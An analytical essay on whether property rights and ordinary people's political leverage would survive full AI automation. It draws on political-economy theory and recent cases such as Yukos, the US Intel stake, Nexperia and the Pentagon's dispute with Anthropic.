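Most models of an automated economy take secure property for granted. Jan Kulveit criticised them for this in 2026, pointing out that a property right is often just a row in a database that a state or a company keeps. The row has value because the state can identify violators, can use force against them, and chooses to enforce the right neutrally. Communist and colonial governments have chosen otherwise. Economists who treat property as stable are therefore making an assumption about politics, often without mentioning it.

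The example firm's share register has ten thousand rows, one for each shareholder. A government could order the registrar to change all of them in an afternoon, without first sending anyone to a mine.

Kulveit also warned against leaving out several big questions at once. If a forecast ignores ten of them, and each has a 40% chance of overturning the result, the forecast has only about a 0.6% chance of being right. The true figure could be much higher, since the answers may be related and some errors may cancel out. We also can't conclude from this criticism that owners would lose. That depends on why governments have protected property so far, and on whether they would still have those reasons.

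### Why a ruler might tax instead of seizing

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Mancur Olson asked why people in parts of China in the 1920s preferred the warlord Feng Yuxiang, who taxed them heavily, to the roving gangs he fought. A roving gang gains by taking everything, but a bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out does better by taking a regular share, because people go on producing when they can keep part of what they produce. He can also gain from public works. If he takes half of all income, he profits from building a road whenever it adds more than $2 to people's income for each $1 he spends.

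This restraint lasts only if the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose a country's machines produce 100 a year. The ruler can take 40 of this in tax, and the owners reinvest half of the other 60, so output grows by 3% a year. If he seizes the machines instead, and his officials run them badly and nobody invests, he gets 60 in the first year and 5% less each year after that. Taxing brings him more in total only from the twelfth year, so a ruler who expects a coup within a decade seizes the machines.

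AI managers would make seizure more attractive. If they ran the machines as well as the owners had, the ruler could collect 100, reinvest 30 and keep 70, which would also grow by 3% a year. This is more than taxing would bring in every year, since tax revenue would start at only 40, so even a ruler who expected to stay for life would gain by seizing. Private owners would have some protection if they could make capital grow faster than the state could. If they managed 15% a year and the state only 10%, the ruler's total income from taxing would catch up with the total from seizing in the twentieth year. Private owners might well achieve faster growth because many owners try many different things, though a state could also set several AI managers to compete.

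Faster movement of capital can make owners safer or less safe. A ruler whose taxpayers can easily send their wealth abroad has to offer them better terms than other rulers do. But if he expects the wealth to be gone by next year whatever he does, he should take it now, as the roving gang does. Automated soldiers might make him harder to overthrow, which in Olson's theory would make him more patient and owners safer. But if AI managers made seizure more profitable from the first year, his patience would no longer protect them.

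### What investors can and can't punish

Block's account of officials who give way when investors lose confidence resembles the theory that any government in a capitalist economy must keep owners happy because everyone's future income depends on owners' investment. Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein built a model of this theory in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988) and found it only partly right.

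A government can tax only the profits that owners take out of their firms, not the profits they reinvest. Suppose an owner can take out $1 now, or reinvest it and take out $1.20 next year. If a permanent 50% tax is already in place, she chooses between $0.50 now and $0.60 next year, so waiting still earns her 20% and she has no reason to invest less. But if she hears today that the tax will start next year, she chooses between $1 now and $0.60 next year, so she stops investing. Investors can therefore punish a government for what they expect it to do, but they have much less power over it once a well-designed tax is in place.

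A government is vulnerable between announcing a policy and enforcing it, because owners can use that time to move their assets. They can send money and software abroad in minutes, while a parliament may debate a tax for months. A government can respond by acting without warning or by restricting transfers first. If it had AI managers, it could also invest in the owners' place. A ruler who no longer relied on soldiers and police with families to feed might also be more willing to endure shortages caused by the loss of capital.

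Wealth held abroad is also safe only while the foreign government chooses to protect it. In 2022 the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. Private owners usually get more protection than a hostile state's central bank, but they face this risk too.

### Bargains among people with weapons

Olson's settled bandit has a monopoly on force. *Violence and Social Orders*, by Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast (2009), argues that few rulers in history have had one. Lords, generals and clan chiefs each had armed followers. They kept the peace by granting one another privileges that were worth more in peacetime, such as land or the sole right to trade through a port, so a lord who started a war would put his own income at risk. In such a society, keeping property depends on who the owner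 is and who will fight for him, so he may lose it when he falls out of favour.

By the 19th century, powerful people in Britain, France and the United States had made rights secure among themselves, created organisations that outlived their members, and put the armed forces under a single political authority. North, Wallis and Weingast think these steps made it possible to give the same rights to everyone else, which is why a shareholder today doesn't need armed followers to protect their property.

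In this theory, people who command force leave owners alone partly because they profit from what owners do. A general who takes over a factory gains little if only the owner can run it. With AI managers, the general would no longer need the owner. Armies of machines could weaken the bargain, because a leader who can deploy an army without its officers' agreement has fewer people to buy off. Capital that moves easily could also make peace less stable, since a general with a fortune abroad loses less when fighting closes the port.

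In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores an extreme scenario in which a country's military power no longer depends on the size of its population. Carvalho notes that industry was essential to national security mainly during major wars, when governments nationalised factories or directed what they made. Henry Ford's plants, for example, switched from cars to bombers in the Second World War. AI could be essential all the time, so Carvalho expects the leading AI companies to become partnerships with the state and part of its security apparatus.

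The companies would gain power from this too. They could deny a country access to their systems, which would be the equivalent of a national strike. So a partnership might protect the owners of a leading AI company better than courts protect other owners, as long as the government couldn't run the systems without them. It wouldn't protect the owners of furniture factories in this way.

### How the very rich defend their wealth

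In *Oligarchy* (2011), Jeffrey Winters argued that very rich people everywhere use their resources to defend their wealth, but that they face different threats. Where the law is weak, they must defend the property itself. Medieval lords did this with their own soldiers, while rich families in Suharto's Indonesia relied on the favour of one ruler. In countries like the United States, the state defends their property, so they have given up their private armies. They concentrate instead on defending their income from taxes, and employ lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to do it.

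AI would make expert tax help cheaper, but the very rich can already afford the best. Tax offices often can't, so they might gain more from good AI systems than the people they investigate. Inspectors would still struggle to trace income that moves through countries that don't share their records.

A billionaire who no longer trusted the state could buy a thousand armed robots without having to find a thousand loyal guards, but few owners could afford robots that were a match for the state's. Winters's history also suggests that owners with private armies were not very secure, because they had to fear each other. Ordering armed robots would also give a government a good reason to move against an owner before the robots arrived.

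| Change | When it favours owners | When it favours the state |
|---|---|---|
| AI can manage seized assets | Private owners still make capital grow much faster, or a supplier can switch the AI off | The state has its own AI, or the seized system works for any holder |
| Capital moves faster across borders | Wealth is in money or software, and another country will protect it | Wealth is in land, mines or power stations, or the state acts before owners can leave |
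| Force needs few willing people | Owners command machines that the state can't defeat or do without | The state commands the machines, and no soldier has to agree to a seizure |

On balance, the first and third changes favour the state, because most owners have no army, and no AI system that the state can't replace. Mobility favours owners, but mainly those whose wealth isn't in land or other fixed assets.

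### After the mine is dug

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how owners lose bargaining power once they can't move their investment. Before a foreign company builds a mine, the government needs its money and skill, so the company can demand good terms. After building the mine, the company can't move it, and the original deal becomes obsolete. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

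Suppose the example firm is considering a $1 billion mine abroad and needs a return of 10%, or $100 million a year. The mine would earn $200 million a year after running costs, and the government offers a tax rate of 30%. That would leave the firm $140 million a year, so it builds the mine. If it left later, it could sell the equipment for only $100 million, so it will stay as long as it keeps more than $10 million a year. The government can therefore raise the tax to almost 95% before the firm leaves. A firm that foresees this will either not build or ask for guarantees first.

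Companies kept more bargaining power when the host country needed something new from them each year, such as better technology or access to foreign customers. A data centre fits this pattern better than a mine does. If AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, the rate Trammell and Patel cite, the chips in a seized data centre would lose half their value in about two years. The government would then need a supplier to replace them, and the supplier might refuse. If the government also controlled factories that could make equally good chips without outside help, it could replace them itself, and the data centre's owner would be as exposed to seizure as the owner of a mine.

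### How often have governments taken firms?

In *Expropriation as an Attempt to Control Foreign Firms in LDCs*, Stephen Kobrin (1984) counted forced takings of foreign firms in developing countries, including forced sales and renegotiations as well as outright seizures. Kobrin treated all the firms a country took in one industry in one year as a single act, and found about 560 acts between 1960 and 1979. The annual number peaked at 83 in 1975 and fell below 20 by the end of the decade. Michael Minor later extended the count and found fewer than 20 acts in total from 1980 to 1992.

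Most of these governments picked out particular firms or industries, and only a few tried to take nearly everything. Oil and mining were common targets, which fits Vernon's argument. By the late 1970s, governments had taken many of the most tempting targets. After the debt crisis of the 1980s, many governments also needed foreign money too badly to frighten investors.

Kobrin also attributed the decline in seizures to governments having learned to tax and regulate foreign firms well enough to get what they wanted without owning them. This reason matters more for advanced automation, because a government that could use AI to check every invoice and monitor every machine might have less need to own a company. The decline is therefore good evidence that governments found easier alternatives to seizure, but weaker evidence that they came to respect property.

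The counts also leave out domestic owners and rich countries. The decline wasn't permanent, either. Venezuela demanded majority stakes in several foreign oil projects in 2007, when oil prices were high, and took over the stakes of ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips after they refused. Argentina took 51% of the oil company YPF from its Spanish owner in 2012 and agreed two years later to pay about $5 billion for the stake.

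Russia took Yukos, one of its largest oil companies, without passing a law to nationalise it. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled the company, was the richest person in the country and had funded opposition parties. Police arrested him in October 2003, and the tax authorities later claimed more than $27 billion from Yukos. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main production business for $9.35 billion. An unknown company won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that company within days. A court declared Yukos bankrupt in 2006.

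In 2014 an international tribunal in The Hague awarded the former majority shareholders of Yukos more than $50 billion. It found that Russia had mainly wanted to bankrupt the company and take over its assets rather than collect taxes. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025, but Russia has refused to pay, and Rosneft has kept the oil fields.

Many observers thought Vladimir Putin had an understanding with Russia's billionaires that they could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics, and most of the other billionaires did keep theirs. Property held on those terms looks like the privileges that North, Wallis and Weingast describe. The seizure may have done economic harm of the kind Olson predicted. Russian oil output grew by around 10% a year in 2003 and 2004 but by less than 3% in 2005, although higher oil taxes also discouraged drilling.

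Rosneft could run Yukos's oil fields because the engineers and oil workers stayed at their jobs. The state also needed prosecutors, tax inspectors and judges to cooperate. AI systems could do much of both groups' work, so a future government might need far fewer people to cooperate in order to take a company this way.

### Governments that want shares

Governments have recently shown more interest in owning technology companies. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid $20.47 a share, when the market price was nearly $25, and funded the purchase with grants it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid. Intel's board agreed to the deal, but two weeks earlier President Donald Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The deal left each of the other shareholders with a smaller percentage of the company.

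The government took no seat on Intel's board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. It therefore gained a claim on Intel's value but little formal say in the company's decisions. A president may not need a board seat to influence a company, since he can publicly call for its chief executive to resign, but he could do that before the government owned any shares.

Proposals for public stakes in AI companies have so far remained talk. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in 2026 that the public hold a 50% stake in them. On 5 June, days after Sanders had made a similar case, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). "It would be a beautiful thing," he told reporters. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) described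 a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reported that Anthropic was staying out of it. Trump was still exploring the idea later that month, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026).

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In an interview that TIME published on 1 October, Trump said he would not nationalise the leading AI companies. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He also said that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration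 both denied having discussed a government stake in Anthropic.

If the example firm issued new shares to give a government a 5% stake, each shareholder's stake would fall from $1 million to $950,000. With a 50% stake for the government, it would fall to $500,000, and nobody could outvote the government if its shares carried votes. Even a 5% voting stake would give the government more than 500 times as many votes as any other shareholder.

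A 5% stake would give the US government a smaller claim on profits than its 21% corporate tax already does. Of each $100 of taxable profit, the stake would entitle it to about $4 of the $79 left after tax. Shares would bring in more than taxes from a company that is growing fast but has little taxable profit, and an AI company may be in that position for years.

Owners may have good reasons to offer such a stake. By Olson's logic, a government that shares in a company's growth has more to lose by harming it. A company might also give up 5% to avoid a demand for 50%, though it would be hard to call that entirely free consent. But giving up a stake doesn't protect the company from a later government that wants more, unless something prevents that government from asking.

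### Governments that want decisions

The Dutch government took control of some decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia without taking shares. Nexperia, which makes basic chips for cars and other products, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the minister of economic affairs used the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The order allowed him to block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia or Dutch and European interests, while normal production continued, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

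The Dutch government intervened at Nexperia because it feared that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving technology, money and other assets to a foreign entity, according to its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The ability to move capital is supposed to protect owners from the state, but in this case it gave the state a reason to intervene.

A Dutch court went further than the minister. At the request of some of Nexperia's own board members, it suspended Zhang, appointed a director with the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of the company's shares to a trustee. The government says it had no part in this. However, a court filing showed that American officials had told the Dutch government that Zhang should go if Nexperia was to avoid trade restrictions, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker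 Nexperia* (2026). Wingtech remained the owner, but Nexperia said that Wingtech could not vote its shares.

China responded in October 2025 by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which sent carmakers looking for other suppliers (The Independent, *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*). China later lifted the block, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November 2025. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company.

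By November 2026 Nexperia was suing Zhang, its parent company Wingtech and others for an estimated $2 billion in damages, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On 11 November the court ordered Wingtech and its leaders to stop interfering with Nexperia's business, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Wingtech says the fines for disobeying could reach €300 million. The court-appointed officials may now ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake.

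Wingtech says these officials proposed a split that would leave it with the Chinese companies and only a minority of the rest, and calls this "expropriation". The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech and say no one has decided to reduce its stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

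In practice, the company has already split along the border. The officials run Nexperia from the Netherlands but say that Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries. A court in the Chinese city of Dongguan has frozen Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan. Each side controls roughly what its own country's courts can reach, regardless of who the registered shareholders are. Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value in 2026 by mid-November, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026), though the dispute may not explain the whole fall.

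AI managers would have helped the Dutch officials run the business in Europe but would not have given them control of the Chinese plant. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to make up for the lost supply. So a state that seizes one part of an international company may get much less than the value of the whole, which gives foreign owners some protection, particularly if their own government is willing to retaliate.

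The US Department of Defense used its power as a customer in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's contracts banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused in late February, and in early March Hegseth declared the company's products a supply chain risk, according to a summary of the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

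The administration did more than stop buying from Anthropic, which any customer is free to do. Trump banned the whole federal government from using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In August a federal judge in San Francisco blocked both orders and one of two formal risk designations. Gellis and Masnick (2026) report in *supply chain risk* that the judge found the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views and denied it a fair process.

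Anthropic lost its case against the other designation, which rests on a different law. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the department could exclude Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October it asked for a new hearing, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). As of 20 November, the full court seemed likely to rehear the case, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

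The government has taken no shares in Anthropic, and the company kept its restrictions, though this did it serious harm. Its owners were able to refuse partly because the company had other customers. A company that sold only to the military would have had to give way or close.

The appeals court's majority worried that models with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Armies have always depended on soldiers who might refuse an order, and as machines replace soldiers, a company that supplies the AI could gain a similar power. That would strengthen the company's owners but also give the state a strong reason to take the power away. The state could do so by demanding different contract terms, as Hegseth did, or by building its own models. If it had a copy of a supplier's model that it could run and update without help, it would not need to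 acquire the owners' shares or get their permission.

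## Can people without capital still force a change of ownership?

Most people own little or no capital, but for the past two centuries owners and rulers have needed them to work and to fight. People who could refuse to do either had leverage, even where they couldn't vote. Full automation would remove most of that leverage, so they would have to rely mainly on other sources of influence.

### Why elites have shared power

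*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2005) argues that elites usually create democracy because they fear revolution. In its theory, a rich elite runs the state and a poorer majority usually can't organise. Occasionally a war or a depression gives the majority a chance to threaten revolution. The elite can then use force, offer money or extend the vote.

The cheapest way for an elite to prevent a revolution would be to offer people money, if they believed the payments would continue. But the threat of revolution soon passes, and then the elite has little reason to keep paying. People foresee this and may revolt anyway. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because the majority will set future taxes itself. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, said in 1831 that the principle of his plan to extend the vote was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

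Suppose a country produces 100 a year, with 60 going to the elite and 40 to the majority. A revolution would destroy 40 and leave the other 60 to the majority. Under democracy, the majority would vote for taxes that move 25 from the elite to themselves, but no more, because higher taxes would discourage too much work and investment. The majority would then have 65, which is more than the 60 they would get from a revolution.

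An elite that kept power could promise the same 25. But if people thought they had only an even chance of getting it, the promise would be worth 12.5 to them, and they would expect 52.5 in total. They would revolt, because they would get 60 from a revolution. The elite must therefore choose between democracy, which leaves it with 35, and repression. If repression costs 30, the elite keeps only 30, so it chooses democracy.

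*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) concludes that a majority able to threaten revolt nearly all the time may never get the vote, because people know the elite will have to keep paying them. In the example, a promise of payment is enough to prevent revolt once people see at least an 80% chance of getting the money. The paper suggests that this may explain why 19th-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its time, introduced a welfare state. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) discusses Acemoglu and Robinson's later correction to the paper's formal result.

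Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. In England and Wales, the Gini coefficient for income fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901, though part of that fall came from a growing number of skilled workers. Factory owners paid more tax but mostly kept their factories. In this theory, owners share power to avoid losing their property altogether.

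The evidence for the theory is mixed. Revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848 came shortly before democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, but many large demonstrations have led to no obvious reform, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. According to the University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*, later research found that states could not collect redistributive taxes before they extended the vote, so the elite could hardly have offered the transfers in the model. Modern governments can collect such taxes, which makes it easier for a ruler today to buy people off without sharing power.

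### How automation changes the choice

In the example, repression costs 30. Suppose that 20 of this is output lost to strikes and the other 10 is spending on soldiers and police. Automation could remove most of both.

| | Elite's income | Cost of repression | Left after repression | Left after sharing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers can strike | 60 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Strikes no longer stop production | 60 | 10 | 50 | 35 |
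| Machines also do the policing, and nearly all income goes to the elite | 95 | 2 | 93 | 40 at most |

Taking away the majority's ability to strike is enough to make the elite choose repression. In the last row, the majority could still get 60 from a successful revolution, so democracy would have to give it at least that much. The elite would therefore choose repression even if repression had a 50% chance of failing and leaving the elite with nothing. Sharing power would be better for the elite only if the chance of failure were above 57%.

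Automation would make it harder for people to seize the machines, but it would also give them much more reason to try, since they would be living on 5 instead of 40. If the machines worked just as well for whoever seized them, a revolution might also destroy far less than 40. Acemoglu and Robinson find similar opposing effects for inequality in general. Democracy is most likely to emerge at middling levels of inequality, because few people in very equal societies want a revolution, and the elite in very unequal ones will do a lot to prevent redistribution. They think this helps explain why South Africa's white rulers held out until 1994.

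The theory treats the rich and the rulers as one group, which describes modern democracies poorly. The example firm's shareholders don't command an army, and they can't turn armed machines on voters if an elected government commands those machines. If a general takes command, he can ignore both voters and shareholders. Owners therefore don't necessarily gain when the public gets weaker, because a weaker public may be unable to stop a dictator from seizing anyone's property, including theirs.

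Ben Garfinkel used the theory in 2021 to argue that democracy may not last. As Trammell and Patel summarise his argument, industrialisation gave economic power to a large mass of workers who could easily organise, and once AI takes that power away, they will lose their political power too. *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of explanations for the rise of democracy, also concludes that large-scale automation of labour and rising inequality are the greatest threats to democracy. But Boix, in *AI and Democracy*, thinks that although AI may divide owners and highly skilled people from other workers in rich democracies, this need not erode democracy.

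### Would people end up like the citizens of oil states?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) base their pessimism on countries that depend on revenue from oil or minerals. A government that taxes people's work has a financial reason to build schools and roads, because educated people earn more, while one funded by oil needs only enough workers and roads to get the oil to a port. Drago and Laine expect a similar problem, the "intelligence curse", once AI does most of the work, because governments would get their money from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and would gain nothing by investing in people.

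They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the revenue of the average government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75% of the Saudi government's revenue.

Drago and Laine acknowledge that oil money doesn't always lead rulers to neglect their people. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s and later earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt.

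Drago and Laine object that a ruler who gives in to such a threat could return to repression later, and that AI would help him spot the next revolt early. Child mortality in Oman kept falling for decades after the country's main rebellion ended in the 1970s, which is some evidence against the first point. Oman's history provides little evidence about the second, since no ruler has yet had that kind of AI.

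When Norway found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials and a working legal system. Its government saved much of the money in a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Other countries may struggle to copy this. *Will good governance cure the resource curse?*, from Norway's aid agency, Norad, quotes a speaker who joked that a country would have to start with 4.5 million Norwegians. But rich democracies already have much of what Norway had, so its example is more relevant to them than Equatorial Guinea's.

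Researchers disagree about how much oil weakens democracy. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* finds that fifteen years after oil countries' output peaked, their average democracy score was about nine percentage points above the trend. The paper compares each country with its own past, which avoids some of the problems of comparing countries as different as Norway and Nigeria. But the effect came mainly from countries whose output peaked after 1980, so it may depend on the period.

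However, *Tackling the Resource Curse*, a review from the democracy organisation International IDEA, finds problems of theory and method that make it hard to draw conclusions from many studies of the resource curse. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, thinks the variation between countries matters more than the average effect. For every Nigeria or Venezuela, he writes, there is a Norway or a Botswana. Several Gulf states were monarchies long before they exported oil, so oil may have preserved autocracy there without creating it. If AI income works the same way, it would mainly entrench existing governments, whether democratic or not.

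The analogy is also imperfect because the government in most oil states owns the oil and collects the money directly, whereas private shareholders own most of the capital that AI would run. A government would have to tax these shareholders or take their capital first, so they would have their own reasons to care who runs the state. The intelligence curse could also be worse than the oil version. Rulers of oil states have some reason to prepare for an economy that needs skilled people because oil runs out, but Drago and Laine point out that AI wouldn't.

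### Could votes outlast the strike?

People in a democracy already have the vote and need only keep it. Acemoglu and Robinson think democracy tends to last, because parties and unions form around it and will fight for it, and because the majority may gain more control over the army. Full automation would weaken some of this protection, because unions would have no workers to call out on strike and an army of machines would have no soldiers who might side with protesters. But courts, parties and elections would still exist, and the first government to command such an army could well be elected.

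Governments also support many people whose work they don't need. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to elderly and disabled people. Taxpayers put up with this partly because they all support a legal system that makes the others pay too. These payments are good evidence that people can receive an income without having anything to sell. However, pensioners vote, most of them used to work, and nearly every taxpayer hopes to become a pensioner. A small group of owners might be less willing to support most of the population forever if they never expected to need such help themselves.

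Redistribution might also do less economic damage than it does today. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start businesses. Trammell and Patel point out that this reason disappears when machines do both. They add that people tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than income from work.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that easy redistribution helps voters whose political rights are secure but could endanger weaker rights. When taxes do little damage, the majority votes for higher ones, so the elite has more to lose from democracy. In the example, the majority stopped at 25 because higher taxes would have hurt production. If the majority could take nearly everything without hurting production, the elite would fight much harder to keep it from voting. An elite that kept power could also afford to promise more.

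### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel think people may have power because they can cause damage, not only because they are useful. AI could spread that ability even as it makes labour worthless, for example by helping more people to engineer biological weapons. They hope society can find a milder form of this power, which lets people demand a say but not devastate the world. They compare this to how people could go to the gym once they no longer did the physical work that had kept them fit as a by-product.

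People with a lasting power to disrupt might not even need the vote to secure payments from owners. Owners could never safely stop paying, so their promises of money would be believable, as they are under the frequent threat of revolt in Acemoglu and Robinson's paper.

In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, Jan Kulveit replied that biological weapons mostly endanger people, so they threaten a state less as it relies more on machines. He added that if such threats did work, a large, freely moving population would be a danger to the state, which would want to reduce it. He also expects AI to help the police detect dissent before it can spread, though he doesn't rule out violence in the short term.

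Relying on the power to cause mass death would be reckless even if it worked. If a million people could each release a deadly virus, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year, the chance that at least one of them would do it is about 63% a year. A strike is much safer, because one person can do little damage alone and everyone can go back to work the next day. The threat of a strike is also more credible, because a strike puts pressure on the employer without killing the strikers' families.

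Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a switch that turns off some machines, which could work more like a strike. If 10,000 people each had a switch for one ten-thousandth of the example firm's machines, one person could stop 0.01% of production, and 6,000 acting together could stop 60%. The hard part would be dividing up the machines, since whoever could switch off the power station could stop everything. Trammell and Ho warn that building such a system badly would carry immense risks, and they offer the idea mainly to show how direct control could be.

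Owners could also weaken the effect of the switches by adding machines without them. If the stock of machines grew by 20% a year and none of the new ones had switches, only 16% of machines would have one after ten years. People without capital would therefore still depend on the law to make owners fit switches to new machines and to stop them from disabling existing switches.

### Moving income or moving control

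A government can give people income from capital without giving them any capital. Suppose an economy has only two people, whose capital earns them $190 and $10 a year. If the government taxes this income at 50% and divides the money equally, they end up with $145 and $55. If it instead takes half of each person's capital and divides that equally, they end up with the same incomes. But the poorer person owns 5% of the capital in the first case and 27.5% in the second. If capital carries votes, only the second policy gives that person more say over the machines.

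Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare the main proposals in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their analysis, only universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital, directly changes who owns it. A basic income funded by capital taxes reduces income inequality but leaves ownership unchanged. With a 100% tax, everyone could have the same income while a few people still owned all the machines. Growiec and colleagues suspect that those owners would hide their capital, move it abroad or lobby to keep the payments from growing as fast as the economy.

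Trammell and Patel think taxes can do more than this, as long as the rate rises with wealth. For an owner who earns 20% a year and reinvests nine tenths of it, a 50% tax on the return would cut the fortune's growth from 18% a year to 9%, so people who paid a lower rate could catch up. Growiec and colleagues miss this effect because they assume the distribution of capital stays the same unless a policy changes it directly. The tax would also slow the economy's growth, since an economy of machines that build machines grows only as fast as people reinvest.

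Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances most heavily. Around half of what people leave is money they meant to spend but didn't live long enough to use, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do. A flat tax on everything people buy, with the revenue shared out equally, needn't discourage saving at all, but it wouldn't stop a few people from eventually owning all the capital.

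The kind of capital a government taxes also matters. Some economists have proposed a "token tax" on the use of AI models. Growiec and colleagues expect this tax to help at first but become less effective, because software is easy to copy and most income would eventually go to owners of scarcer things, such as chips and robots. Another proposal is for the state to auction permits to build robots and computing capacity, then share out the money. This would be harder to evade because owners would have to pay before building anything. The state would also control how many machines they built, though not what the machines did.

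### Who would hold the votes?

If citizens received shares, many might sell them, and the shares would end up with the people who save most. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate them. That would protect people from losing their shares, but it would take away the owner's right to sell.

A single gift of shares might not change ownership for long. Suppose citizens received 10% of all capital and spent everything it earned, while other owners reinvested enough for their capital to grow by 10% a year. After 20 years, the citizens would own only 1.6% of the total. To prevent this, the law could make citizens reinvest part of their income, or make companies keep giving them new shares.

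A public wealth fund could vote all its shares together and invest in private firms that are closed to small savers. Trammell and Ho think such a fund might give citizens more influence than millions of separate shareholdings would, if it were democratically controlled. Like any large shareholder, the fund would also have good reason to pay for checks on managers that small shareholders wouldn't fund.

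The danger is that citizens would control the fund only through politicians. Norway's fund holds small stakes in thousands of companies, all of them abroad. But if a fund owned most of a country's capital, anyone who seized the government would also control that capital. Shares held by individuals would be harder to misuse all at once, though the same government could still cancel them. Trammell and Patel see wide distribution of power as the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy. Without that aim, they write, the state might as well own everything and share out the income.

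### When owners can leave

All these policies become harder if owners can move their capital abroad, and Trammell and Patel expect automation to make that easier. Owners can shift capital by building their next factory in another country, without moving the existing one. Suppose someone has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, after the first raises its taxes, puts all new investment in the second. With a return of 5% a year, the second country has twice as much of the owner's capital as the first after about eight years. With a return of 20%, this takes just over two years.

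Factories that need no skilled workers could also go almost anywhere, including international waters and eventually space. Countries could try to agree on a common tax and punish those that undercut it. After a 2010 US law threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers, Switzerland gave up its bank secrecy. But tax havens have small economies today partly because they have few people. In an automated world, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the countries trying to punish it.

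| Measure | What citizens get | Who decides what the machines do | What happens if owners leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax that pays for a basic income | Income | Existing owners, within the law | Revenue falls as they invest elsewhere |
| Land and resource tax | Income, but only about 5% of the total at today's prices | Existing owners, within the law | The land stays and still pays |
| Permits for robots and computing | Income | Existing owners, but the state limits how many machines they build | They build where they need no permit |
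| Public wealth fund | Income or public services | The state, through its shares | Dividends continue from firms it already part-owns |
| Individual shares | Capital and its income | Citizens, if the shares carry votes | Dividends continue from firms they already part-own |

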